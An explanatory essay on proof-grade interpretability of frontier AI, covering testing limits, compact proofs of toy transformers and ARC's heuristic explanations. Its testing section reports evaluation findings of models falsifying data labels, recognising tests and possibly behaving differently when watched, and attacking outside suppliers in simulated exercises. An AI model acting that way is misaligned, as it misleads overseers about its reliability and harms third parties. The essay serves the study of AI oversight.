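# Is proof-grade interpretability of frontier AI models a worthwhile research bet?

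## What is being bet on, and what counts as proof-grade understanding

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Much of this work yields partial explanations, such as which part of a model responds to a given concept. Some researchers want proof-grade interpretability, an understanding exact enough to prove how a model will behave on inputs nobody has tried, or at least to calculate it with a controlled margin of error. Supporters hope it will provide assurance that testing cannot. Critics, including leaders of the best-known interpretability teams, think it is out of reach for the largest models and prefer to build partial tools that help with safety problems now.

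A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs improve, and they normally stay fixed once the model is in use. The activations are the intermediate results that the network computes from a particular input, so they change with each question a user types in.

Nobody writes the procedure that a network's weights encode. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. One of its examples is a small network that learned clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. People do such sums by carrying, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers worked this out only after the network had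 learned it. To reverse-engineer a network, researchers break it into components, hypothesise what each one does, and test those hypotheses. A circuit is a group of components, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out a recognisable step of the computation.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals such as better control. People who accept this definition can still disagree about whether to pursue prediction or the other practical goals, and much of the dispute over proof-grade work is about that choice.

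The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, with billions to trillions of weights. In December 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's model for the hardest projects, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the new Claude models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during testing before release. No one has a complete mechanistic account of a model this large.

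### What testing leaves open

Without such an account, developers judge a model mostly by running it. They draw inputs, collect the outputs and count the failures. This is called Monte Carlo sampling, and its limit can be found with a short calculation.

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws N inputs at random and sees no failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^N. The largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

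(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/N. After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be up to about 1%. Drug safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that no patient in a trial had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, includes tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained what harm false labels would do, the model falsified none in 20,000 runs. That is good evidence that the explanation made a difference. But the rule still gives an upper limit of 3/20,000, or 0.015%, so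 a billion similar requests could produce as many as 150,000 falsifications. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion would require three billion runs without a failure.

Tests are still useful. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result is strong evidence about common harms, and that a benchmark of 520 prompts is more than enough to check for a 1% failure rate. A clean result is weaker evidence about rare harms. Kaur compares a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts with one that fails half as often. A clean result on the same 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the tested model is the worse one by 0.77, a small change. Even a clean result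 on 100,000 prompts cannot halve those odds if the worse model fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 and the other fails half as often.

Testers can also do better than count failures. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would produce a harmful output for each query, even where it had not done so, and extrapolated from the most dangerous queries in the sample to the most dangerous ones in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Proof-grade methods have to beat this sort of forecast, not just the 3/N rule. But the extrapolation needs a trend in the sample, and there is none if a model misbehaves only when a particular phrase appears and no sampled query comes near that phrase.

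All these calculations also assume that the model treats a test as it treats real use, but frontier models can often tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. When one transcript of each kind was picked at random, the models scored the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model in each company's range did best. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) also cites internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

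Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and the same study found no systematic influence on outcomes. Recognising a test may also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute saw GPT-6 Astra attack outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 simulated exercises whose instructions did not mention internet access. If the model did so only because it had correctly worked out that the suppliers were fake, the test overstates the danger. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how often its newest model's awareness of a test shaped a choice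 (43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% in earlier models) but hardly estimates in which direction or by how much.

If a model behaves differently under test, N clean runs bound its failure rate under test but not in use, so the direction of the difference hardly matters for the 3/N rule. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows even more signs of such awareness.

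### Four levels of rigour

Interpretability offers an alternative to sampling only if its results apply to inputs nobody has run, and the extent to which they do varies greatly. To compare results, we can use a hypothetical network with 100 internal components, each switched on for half of all inputs. The network gives a harmful answer whenever 80 or more components are on at once.

The least rigorous kind of result is a circuit shown as an illustration. A researcher draws the 100 components, shows the weights that lead from them to the harmful answer, and tells a plausible story about them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, discusses a real example in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The example is a picture of the weights between an early curve-detecting neuron and a later one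 in an image model. The picture helps explain the later neuron, but it can't rule out a third neuron that cancels the early one's effect. Researchers usually assume there is no such neuron until somebody finds one. An illustration like this provides a hypothesis but doesn't justify any conclusion about untested inputs.

Testing a circuit by intervention gives stronger evidence. The researcher changes an activation while the network is running and checks that the output changes as the account of the circuit predicts. In the example, switching off one component on an input where exactly 80 are on should make the harmful answer disappear. If it does, the component is a cause of the answer and not merely correlated with it. But the researcher has checked this only on a sample of inputs. After 1,000 successful interventions on randomly drawn inputs, the account could still be wrong for up to 0.3%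 of inputs.

To get an estimate with controlled error, the researcher works out the failure rate from the network's structure instead of relying on running it. Suppose the researcher finds nothing in the weights that ties the 100 components together. The natural assumption is that they switch on and off independently, like fair coins, so the chance that 80 or more are on together is about 1 in 1.8 billion. Finding that number by sampling would take billions of runs. The heuristic explanations that ARC develops work at this level. They give a best guess based on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out.

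Such an estimate covers every input of the stated kind, including untested ones, but it is open to revision. Suppose 80 of the components also switch on together whenever a certain phrase appears, and the phrase occurs in one input in a million. The true failure rate is then nearly 2,000 times the estimate. The estimate can be corrected once somebody notices the shared trigger, but until then it is badly wrong, and nobody could tell that from the number alone. A claim of "controlled error" therefore needs backing, such as a theorem that covers a whole class of networks or a record of close agreement with very large samples. ARC says it hopes to search for structure so thoroughly that the conclusion becomes robust.

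A proved bound does not rely on that hope. It assumes nothing unproved, so it must allow for the worst case. If a researcher can prove only that each component is on for half of all inputs, then a changing set of exactly 80 could be on for 62.5% of inputs, with none on for the rest. The best provable limit on the failure rate is then 62.5%, which is too high to be useful. A proof that no two components are correlated would lower the limit to 2.7%. Only a proof of full independence would lower it to 1 in 1.8 billion, and that figure would then be certain. Proving more about the components tightens the bound, and the hard part is proving that structure is absent.

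Compact proofs are an attempt to reach this level. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced them in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using very small networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the core of the method as a verifier, a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation of them, then returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. The bound should be as tight as possible, and the proof should require as little computation as possible.

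Proof-grade interpretability covers both proved bounds and estimates with controlled error. Limiting it to proofs would leave out much of what people are now betting on. ARC turned to estimates because it considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. Unlike the two looser levels, proved bounds and estimates with controlled error both give a number for the failure rate that does not depend on having seen a failure.

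A proof holds only for the inputs and failures it defines. Researchers must replace "the model gives dangerous help" with a mathematical statement, perhaps one based on a second model's score, before they can prove anything about it. They also need a mathematical description of the inputs. Calculating a failure rate from the weights has an advantage over sampling, because it involves no test that the model could recognise. But if the description covers only text that no user would write, a bound on the failure rate for that text does not carry over to real use. Both definitions are easy to write for a toy task, but writing them for a frontier model is itself a research problem.

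### Judging the bet

A research programme can be a good bet even if it will probably fail. Let p now be its chance of success, V the value of success, R the value of what a failed attempt leaves behind, and A the value of what the same people would otherwise have produced. The bet pays on average if

pV + (1 − p)R > A.

Each letter stands for a question about proof-grade interpretability. The first is how likely it is to work on frontier models soon enough to matter. Exact results on toy networks are relevant only to the extent that the methods carry over to frontier models, and the explicit probabilities that advocates offered in summer 2026 are guesses about whether they will. The second is how much success would be worth, which depends on how dangerous the rare failures missed by testing are and whether anyone can define them well enough to bound them. The third is what partial success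 would yield. A method that never reaches a whole frontier model might still estimate the rate of one rare behaviour better than sampling does, or flag outputs that an unusual mechanism produced. The fourth is what the same people could do instead. They could improve tests, monitor deployed models or work on partial interpretability, so the bet should be compared with the best of these.

Whether the bet is worthwhile also depends on how soon failure would show. Suppose ten researchers plan to work for ten years, or 100 researcher-years in total. If a clear test after two years has an 80% chance of leading them to stop, the average falls to 36 researcher-years (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100), and A shrinks with it. The bet can then be worth making at the same long odds, provided that the researchers say beforehand which result would make them stop.

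## 2024: proofs of accuracy built from understood mechanisms

Running a very small network on every possible input proves how accurate it is. With funding from ARC, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues investigated whether understanding the network would let them prove its accuracy with less computation. Formal verification takes a lot of work even for ordinary software, so *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* deals with about the simplest task that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn.

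### A network that finds the largest number

The network takes K whole numbers from 0 to 63 as input and should output the largest. In the main experiment K is 4, so for 12, 60, 33, 7 the right answer is 60. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the possible sequences. On average, the networks give the right answer for 99.92% of all sequences.

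Each network has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. An attention head gives every item in the input a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. It then outputs an average of the values it computes from the items, weighted by their shares.

The team reverse-engineered one network with standard interpretability methods and confirmed that the other 150 work the same way. The attention score rises by about 1.24 points for each step up in the number. Attention grows exponentially with the score, so a 40 gets about 3.4 times as much as a 39. The head then copies the numbers it attends to. Attending to a 40 raises the output score of 40 by about 22 points more than it raises the scores of the other numbers on average. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A direct route from the last number to the output bypasses the head and adds only small terms.

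These averages show where mistakes are likely. For the sequence 40, 39, 12, 5, the head puts 77% of its attention on 40 and nearly all the rest on 39, so 40 leads by about 12 points. For 39, 39, 39, 40, the three 39s together get 47% of the attention. The lead of 40 shrinks to about 1.5 points, so the small terms from the direct route start to matter.

### Covering many inputs at once

For each proof in the paper, a pen-and-paper argument shows that the verifier program's bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The team measured how much arithmetic the program takes to run and how tight its bound is, meaning how close it comes to the true accuracy.

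The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but the team estimates that it takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion. Each number added to the sequence makes 64 times as many sequences possible. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

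The proof can avoid this growth by using the fact that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number, and everything else is error. The head's output is a weighted average, so it can't be worse than the worst item being averaged. In its simplest form, this idea gives a useless accuracy bound of 0%, because the worst conceivable weighting ignores the largest number. So the team proved a sharper version that stays closer to the weightings the network can actually produce.

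To cover all the sequences with 60 as the largest number and 7 as the last, for example, the program checks only those that fill the remaining places with copies of one other number, such as 60, 12, 12, 7 and 60, 33, 33, 7, in the least favourable order. If the network gets these right, the theorem guarantees that it also gets mixtures such as 60, 12, 33, 7 right. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose the largest number, the last and one other, however long the sequence is. This method, which the team calls the cubic proof, guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% using about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force. For sequences of 20 numbers, it still guarantees 88.4% and runs in under two minutes.

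A proof that needs less computation has to avoid checking every such combination, so the researchers used more of what they knew about the network. The attention score depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence, so numbers well below the largest behave much alike. When the largest number is 60 and the gap is 5, the program treats everything from 0 to 55 as one class. It tests a single imaginary stand-in that draws as much attention as any member of the class and damages the output as much as any member. If the network passes, this one check covers more than 9,000 sequences.

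But the program counts any sequence with a number inside the gap as a failure. About 23% of all sequences contain a number one to four below their largest, so using a gap of 5 throughout would lower the guaranteed accuracy by about 23 points before the program checked anything. The actual proof varies the gap from case to case and guarantees 70.2% accuracy using about 2²¹ operations.

This program still multiplies four matrices (grids of weights) to get the full set of attention scores. One pattern in those scores, in which the score grows with the size of the number, is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. The researchers therefore tried keeping the main pattern and bounding the rest. They built 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the kind that needs less computation. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for five of these strategies.

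| Proof | What it uses about the mechanism | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The head attends to one number | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Numbers far below the largest behave alike | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention | Attention scores follow one main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Quadratic attention | The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

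At this network size, the last two proofs take no less computation than the sub-cubic one, but the computation they need to check the attention scores grows more slowly as the network gets larger.

### What the cheaper proofs require

The team compared how much understanding the proofs contain by counting the values each one takes from the network without explaining them. Brute force takes 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion values. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 values unexplained, and the shorter proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs therefore tended to contain more understanding.

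The parts of the proof that were hard to shorten also matched gaps in the researchers' understanding. The network copies 64 different numbers through an internal space of only 32 dimensions, and the researchers could not explain how, so all the proofs that need less compute still work out the copying table in full. The proofs also sometimes improved the researchers' understanding. When they replaced the direct route from the last number with its average, the bound barely changed, which showed that this route hardly depends on the number it reads. These were small discoveries, and the researchers concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight.

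The second finding is that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. In the table, the proofs that use more of the mechanism guarantee less because they also leave out more detail, which weakens the bound however good the explanation is. A fair test therefore compares networks using the same type of proof. In some of the 151 networks the main attention pattern dominates more than in others, so the one-pattern explanation is closer to the truth. Those networks had tighter bounds. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, differences in faithfulness accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. This is decent support for the claim, though the networks are nearly copies of each other.

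### Why small errors compound

The drop from 67.5% to 31.6% in the table comes from structureless noise, the small irregular terms in the weights that have no known pattern. This noise is tiny in the attention scores themselves, but computing those scores means multiplying out four matrices, which takes more work than reading each weight once. The shortest proof one could hope for does little more than read the weights. To get close to that, the researchers split each matrix into its main pattern and a remainder, then bound the combined effect of the remainders.

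Suppose each entry in the remainders is +ε or −ε, with no pattern in the signs. Each entry in the product of two such matrices is a sum of 32 terms, because the network is 32 dimensions wide. With random signs, most of the terms cancel, and the sum is typically √32, or about 5.7, times the size of one term. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all 32 terms have the same sign, so its bound is 5.7 times too large. Joining four matrices takes three multiplications, which raises that factor to 5.7³, or about 180. In a network 10,000 dimensions wide, the factor after the same three multiplications would be a million.

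An inequality that the team uses for these error terms shows where the cancellation gets lost. For a row of numbers a and a matrix B,

max over i, j of [(aB)ᵢ − (aB)ⱼ] ≤ Σₖ |aₖ| × max over i, j of (Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ).

The left side is the largest difference between two attention scores in a row, and only such differences affect the shares. The right side takes little compute, but its absolute values discard the signs that would have let terms cancel. This matters because one step in the input changes the attention score by only 1.24 points. If the noise bound allows an error of more than 6 points, the proof can no longer show that the head gives more attention to 60 than to 55. In the team's crudest version, the noise bound was so large that the accuracy bound was useless.

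In *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a podcast episode from March 2025, Daniel Filan objected that multiplying a few matrices takes little compute, and asked why anyone would avoid it. Gross agreed that it isn't that bad, even in large networks. But large networks have nonlinear steps between the matrices, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Such a step prevents multiplying the matrices together in advance, and considering every possible result of the step amounts to running the network on all the inputs again.

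Gross compares the problem to explaining how a person grows. A full explanation would have to describe growth and also show that nothing in the body acts as a poison, even one that kills in minute doses. Interpretability researchers spend most of their time on the first part. The 2024 paper speculates that there is often no short, human-readable reason why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, better interpretability tools alone would not make worst-case proofs tight, because there would be no such reason for them to find.

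### Proofs as a test of earlier explanations

Two follow-ups applied the method to tasks that other researchers had already interpreted. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network that does clock arithmetic with 59 hours. Its nonlinear step is a layer of 512 neurons that each replace negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU. Earlier researchers knew which waves enter this layer and which come out, but had confirmed what happens in between only by running the network on every input.

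Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. Let a and b be the inputs, c a possible answer and k the frequency of a wave. Then

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once round the circle from −π to π. The right side is largest when c is the correct sum, so the correct answer gets the highest score. Each neuron sits at one angle φ and contributes one rectangle under the curve, as in the schoolbook method of estimating an area with strips.

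The proof bounds the error of this estimate. The part of the curve that matters has a slope of at most 2, which limits how far it can be from the top of each rectangle. The limit is the same for every a, b and c, so one pass over the neurons covers all 3,481 pairs of inputs. In the network the team studied most closely, the proved limit on the relative error was between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency, while the true error was 3% to 5%. Anything under 100% shows that the explanation captures something real, but the proof limits the error of only one layer and doesn't directly limit the error of the whole network. The limit is loose because the rectangles that are too large mostly offset those that are too small, and the researchers don't understand how the network produces this offsetting.

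Yip and colleagues also corrected the accepted account of such networks. They traced the networks' ability to handle certain pairs of inputs to a weaker wave at twice the main frequency, present in most neurons. Under the accepted account, which left this wave out, the correct answer should barely stand out for those pairs.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of how networks combine two shuffles of five objects into one. There are 120 such shuffles, which make 14,400 pairs. Chughtai and colleagues had argued in 2023 that these networks represent the shuffles as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the neurons instead sort the shuffles into classes called cosets.

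Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. The neurons' weights form a small set of points, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere, and each shuffle only rearranges them. An idealised network built this way treats all pairs alike, so one run checks its answers for all 14,400. The rest of the proof bounds the distance between the idealised network and the real one. A pair counts as correct if the idealised network's lead for the right answer exceeds that distance.

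Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Their proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them and guaranteed nothing for about half. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. A proof built on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. When the team examined the networks on which its own proof had failed, many turned out to work differently from its explanation, so the failed proofs had identified networks that the team did not yet understand.

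Intervention tests had not exposed these gaps. Stander and colleagues had altered parts of their networks and seen results that fitted the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on a network for which that explanation could not be right, and the results still seemed to support it. However, a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a needlessly pessimistic step in translating an informal explanation into a bound can make the proof fail even when the explanation is sound.

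### Proof length as a grade

Gross told Filan that he originally wanted proofs about neural networks but, because proofs are so hard to get, came to see them mainly as a way to measure interpretability. He wants a measure that a powerful optimiser can't cheat. When OpenAI used one language model to label the neurons of another, it was hard to say how far to trust the labels. If an automated system produced a proof instead, anyone could grade its understanding by the tightness of the bound and the length of the proof, measured by the time needed to check it rather than to find it.

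He contrasts this with causal scrubbing, a test that randomises the parts of a network that an explanation treats as unimportant and checks whether the behaviour survives. An explanation that just names the whole network passes perfectly. Penalising length doesn't fix this, because "it computes the maximum" is a short, accurate description of a perfect max-finding network but doesn't explain how the network does it. A compact proof has to connect the description to the network's weights. *Evaluating Explanations* likewise recommends compact proofs for scoring explanations obtained by any other method, because the proofs measure accuracy and simplicity together.

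Gross also has a target for how short a proof should be. Running a network on a dataset takes a number of operations roughly equal to the number of weights times the number of inputs. An ideal explanation would reduce this to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, so that the checker reads each weight and each input once. With a billion of each, the number of operations would fall from 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10⁹. The proof about the modular-addition layer comes close to this target for its part of the network.

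He said current interpretability is "horrible" by this standard. He suspects that for a language model, most explanations more complicated than "the network treats these two cases alike" would leave no useful bound. The field is nowhere close to showing that a network will never do some particular thing. He thinks it is much better at discovering how interesting behaviour is possible at all, and its poor results on proofs don't count against that.

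### What might scale

The networks with proved bounds are tiny. In these three papers, the largest transformer with a proved accuracy has roughly 13,000 weights. It picks the largest of ten numbers below 128, and its accuracy is proved to be at least 88.2%. The modular-addition network has about 180,000 weights, but the proof bounds only the error of one layer. A model with a trillion weights is more than five million times the size of the modular-addition network, and none of the three teams proved anything about a network trained on language.

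When Gross spoke to Filan, he was supervising a first step towards language models. His group was training crosscoders, which describe the activations of all a network's layers as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. If the features never influenced each other, a proof could treat them one at a time and skip the individual inputs. They do, so the group planned to measure the interaction between every pair. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, and each needs roughly one run of the network. Gross expected the resulting accuracy bounds to be "almost certainly" worthless unless there were nearly as many features as inputs. He hoped the size of the interactions would show where the explanation was incomplete.

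Filan doubted that lessons from these toy tasks would carry over to language, which has much less symmetry than clock arithmetic or shuffles. Gross answered that he meant symmetry in a more general sense, where cases that differ only in unimportant details, such as a choice between synonyms, get the same treatment. In his view any network that generalises must work this way, or it could not handle inputs it has never seen. He also reported that the tedious part of the max-of-K proofs, bounding the gap between the idealised network and the real one, carried over unchanged to the other two tasks. This supports him on the error-bounding technique, but he had no results yet on whether anyone can find the symmetries in a language model.

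Filan also pointed out that average accuracy is the wrong measure for anyone worried about rare disasters. Gross replied that the proofs already divide the inputs into cases, so it is easy to give the dangerous cases more weight or to ask for a guarantee that no failure exists. But he warned that the bounds might become much worse.

He had found no fundamental obstacle to scaling, and he considered noise the biggest problem. Further training might suppress noise that does nothing useful, and he was advising projects that tried this. Noise from other working parts of the network is harder to deal with, since removing it would break those parts. For that noise, he wanted to rearrange the network so that what now works on average would work systematically. For example, random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles, but confirming this requires comparing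 every pair. Choosing the directions by a rule could guarantee it.

The other option is to drop the worst-case requirement. Filan suggested computing a random sample of the entries in the noisy product and estimating the rest from it. Gross called this a great approach and said he had been looking for someone to pursue it. He would prove what he can about the structured parts of a network and use sampling or default assumptions for the rest. He sees ARC's heuristic explanations in much the same way, though he added that ARC does not.

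## 2022 to early 2025: explanations that estimate instead of prove

ARC funded the compact proofs work but did not expect proofs to scale to large networks, where too many incidental interactions would need worst-case bounds. ARC points out that mathematicians also struggle to prove that structure is absent. The digits of π look random, but in 2024 mathematicians considered it out of reach to prove that each digit appears equally often. People still sensibly guess that one in ten digits is a zero, because they know of no pattern in them.

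ARC wanted to handle the error terms in a network in the same way. Gabriel Wu, who was visiting ARC, tried this on the max-of-K network from the compact proofs paper. His explanation roughly followed the cubic proof but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them. His estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved lower bounds.

### The presumption of independence

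The rule behind such guesses is the presumption of independence. If nobody knows of a relation between two quantities X and Y, the default estimate for the average of their product is the product of their averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

Mathematicians have long made informal estimates by presuming that things are independent unless a relation between them is known. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen. Anyone who later points out a relation between the events can overturn the estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* whether this reasoning could be made as precise as proof.

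Their main example is the number of twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If x being prime had no effect on whether x + 2 is prime, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs. But if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Allowing for this and for similar effects of divisibility by 3, 5 and so on raises the estimate by 32%, to about 8,250. The true count is 8,169.

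The default estimate for primes that differ by one is also about 6,250 pairs, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. Christiano and colleagues distinguish this kind of error, which comes from overlooking a relation between the numbers, from bad luck. The presumption of independence predicts how far a count is likely to stray by chance, but not how likely someone is to notice a new relation.

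Such relations can be hard to notice. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the same reasoning predicts about three solutions in positive whole numbers up to a million, and infinitely many in total, but there are none. A computer search up to a million would hardly have settled the matter, since even if the estimate were right, the search would have had a 5% chance of finding nothing. The estimate fails because every large solution can be built from smaller ones, so if there are no small solutions, there are no solutions at all.

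Unlike a valid proof, which no new fact can overturn, an estimate can go from 100% to 0% as we learn more. Confidence in an estimate therefore depends on the method's track record.

Logic circuits, which pass ones and zeros through a series of gates, are closer to neural networks. Instead of running a circuit on many inputs, one can work out the probability that each gate outputs a 1, gate by gate, treating its inputs as independent. In the paper's example, the last gate outputs a 1 if exactly one of two earlier gates does. The method gives each of the earlier gates a probability of 3/8, so the final estimate is

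3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%.

The true figure is 25%, because the two gates share an input and tend to agree. Tracking correlations between gates improves the estimate, but a large circuit has far too many combinations of gates to track every correlation. A heuristic explanation identifies which correlations matter.

Nobody had a general method for turning such explanations into estimates. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that such a method should have, including that an irrelevant argument should leave the estimate unchanged. They knew of no method with all six, and their own best attempt often produced "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. They also expected that even an ideal method would sometimes become less accurate when given more information. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, so the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises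 the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone who chooses which true facts to point out can usually mislead the method in this way.

### Surprise accounting

ARC also needed a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Its answer is surprise accounting, which scores an explanation in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit and ten heads in a row have 10. The score is

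total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term measures how much the explanation assumes without any apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. These terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound. But both terms are measured in bits, so they can be added, and a lower total means a better explanation.

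ARC's example is a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its two halves have the same layout and receive the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The task is to explain why the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
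| Also: the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also: each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise of finding them all TRUE is 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. An OR of two unrelated values is TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

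The pattern in the NOT gates holds at 15 pairs of places, so it adds 15 bits to the explanation. It makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to 78.1% and reduces the remaining surprise by barely more than those 15 bits. But once we also notice that the seven gates in one half are ANDs exactly where those in the other half are ORs, we can deduce that one half always computes the opposite of the other. One of them must then be TRUE, so the OR is always TRUE and no surprise is left.

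The total can't go much below 23 bits here, because ARC generated one half at random and made the other by negating it. Nobody knows the lowest possible total for a trained network. ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For facts that a network has memorised, the best explanation might be a table that lists them.

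A numerical score also lets a computer search for explanations. In 2024, ARC planned to start with a generic explanation with many adjustable parameters and tune them to minimise total surprise, using the same kind of step-by-step optimisation that trains networks. The tuning would probably have to happen while the network was being trained, so that the explanation could account for any hidden triggers that training introduced.

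### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

A search for explanations can succeed only if explanations exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the no-coincidence principle, which holds that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason behind it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were threes, there should be an explanation that a mathematician could give.

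ARC needs a version of this principle for neural networks. A trained network does far better on its training data than a network with random weights, which would be an outrageous coincidence if there were no reason for it. If networks could do well for no reason, even a perfect method for evaluating explanations would be useless. In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC says it wants to explain a network's performance in full, though not necessarily in a form that people can understand, because it doesn't think it is safe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will make sense to humans.

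An informal principle is hard to argue about, so ARC turned this one into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Consider a circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits. About a million of its inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles inputs like a random shuffle, about one in 1,024 of those million, or about a thousand, will give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none do is around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have none, such as the one that flips every bit, which obviously turns the ten final zeros into ones.

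Under the conjecture, every circuit with the surprising property has it for a reason that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, there is an efficient program that takes a circuit and a fairly short hint. Some hint makes the program accept each circuit with the property, but for 99% of random circuits, no hint does. If the figure were 100%, the hints would amount to proofs, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. The remaining 1% leaves room for explanations that are convincing but not conclusive. ARC writes that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

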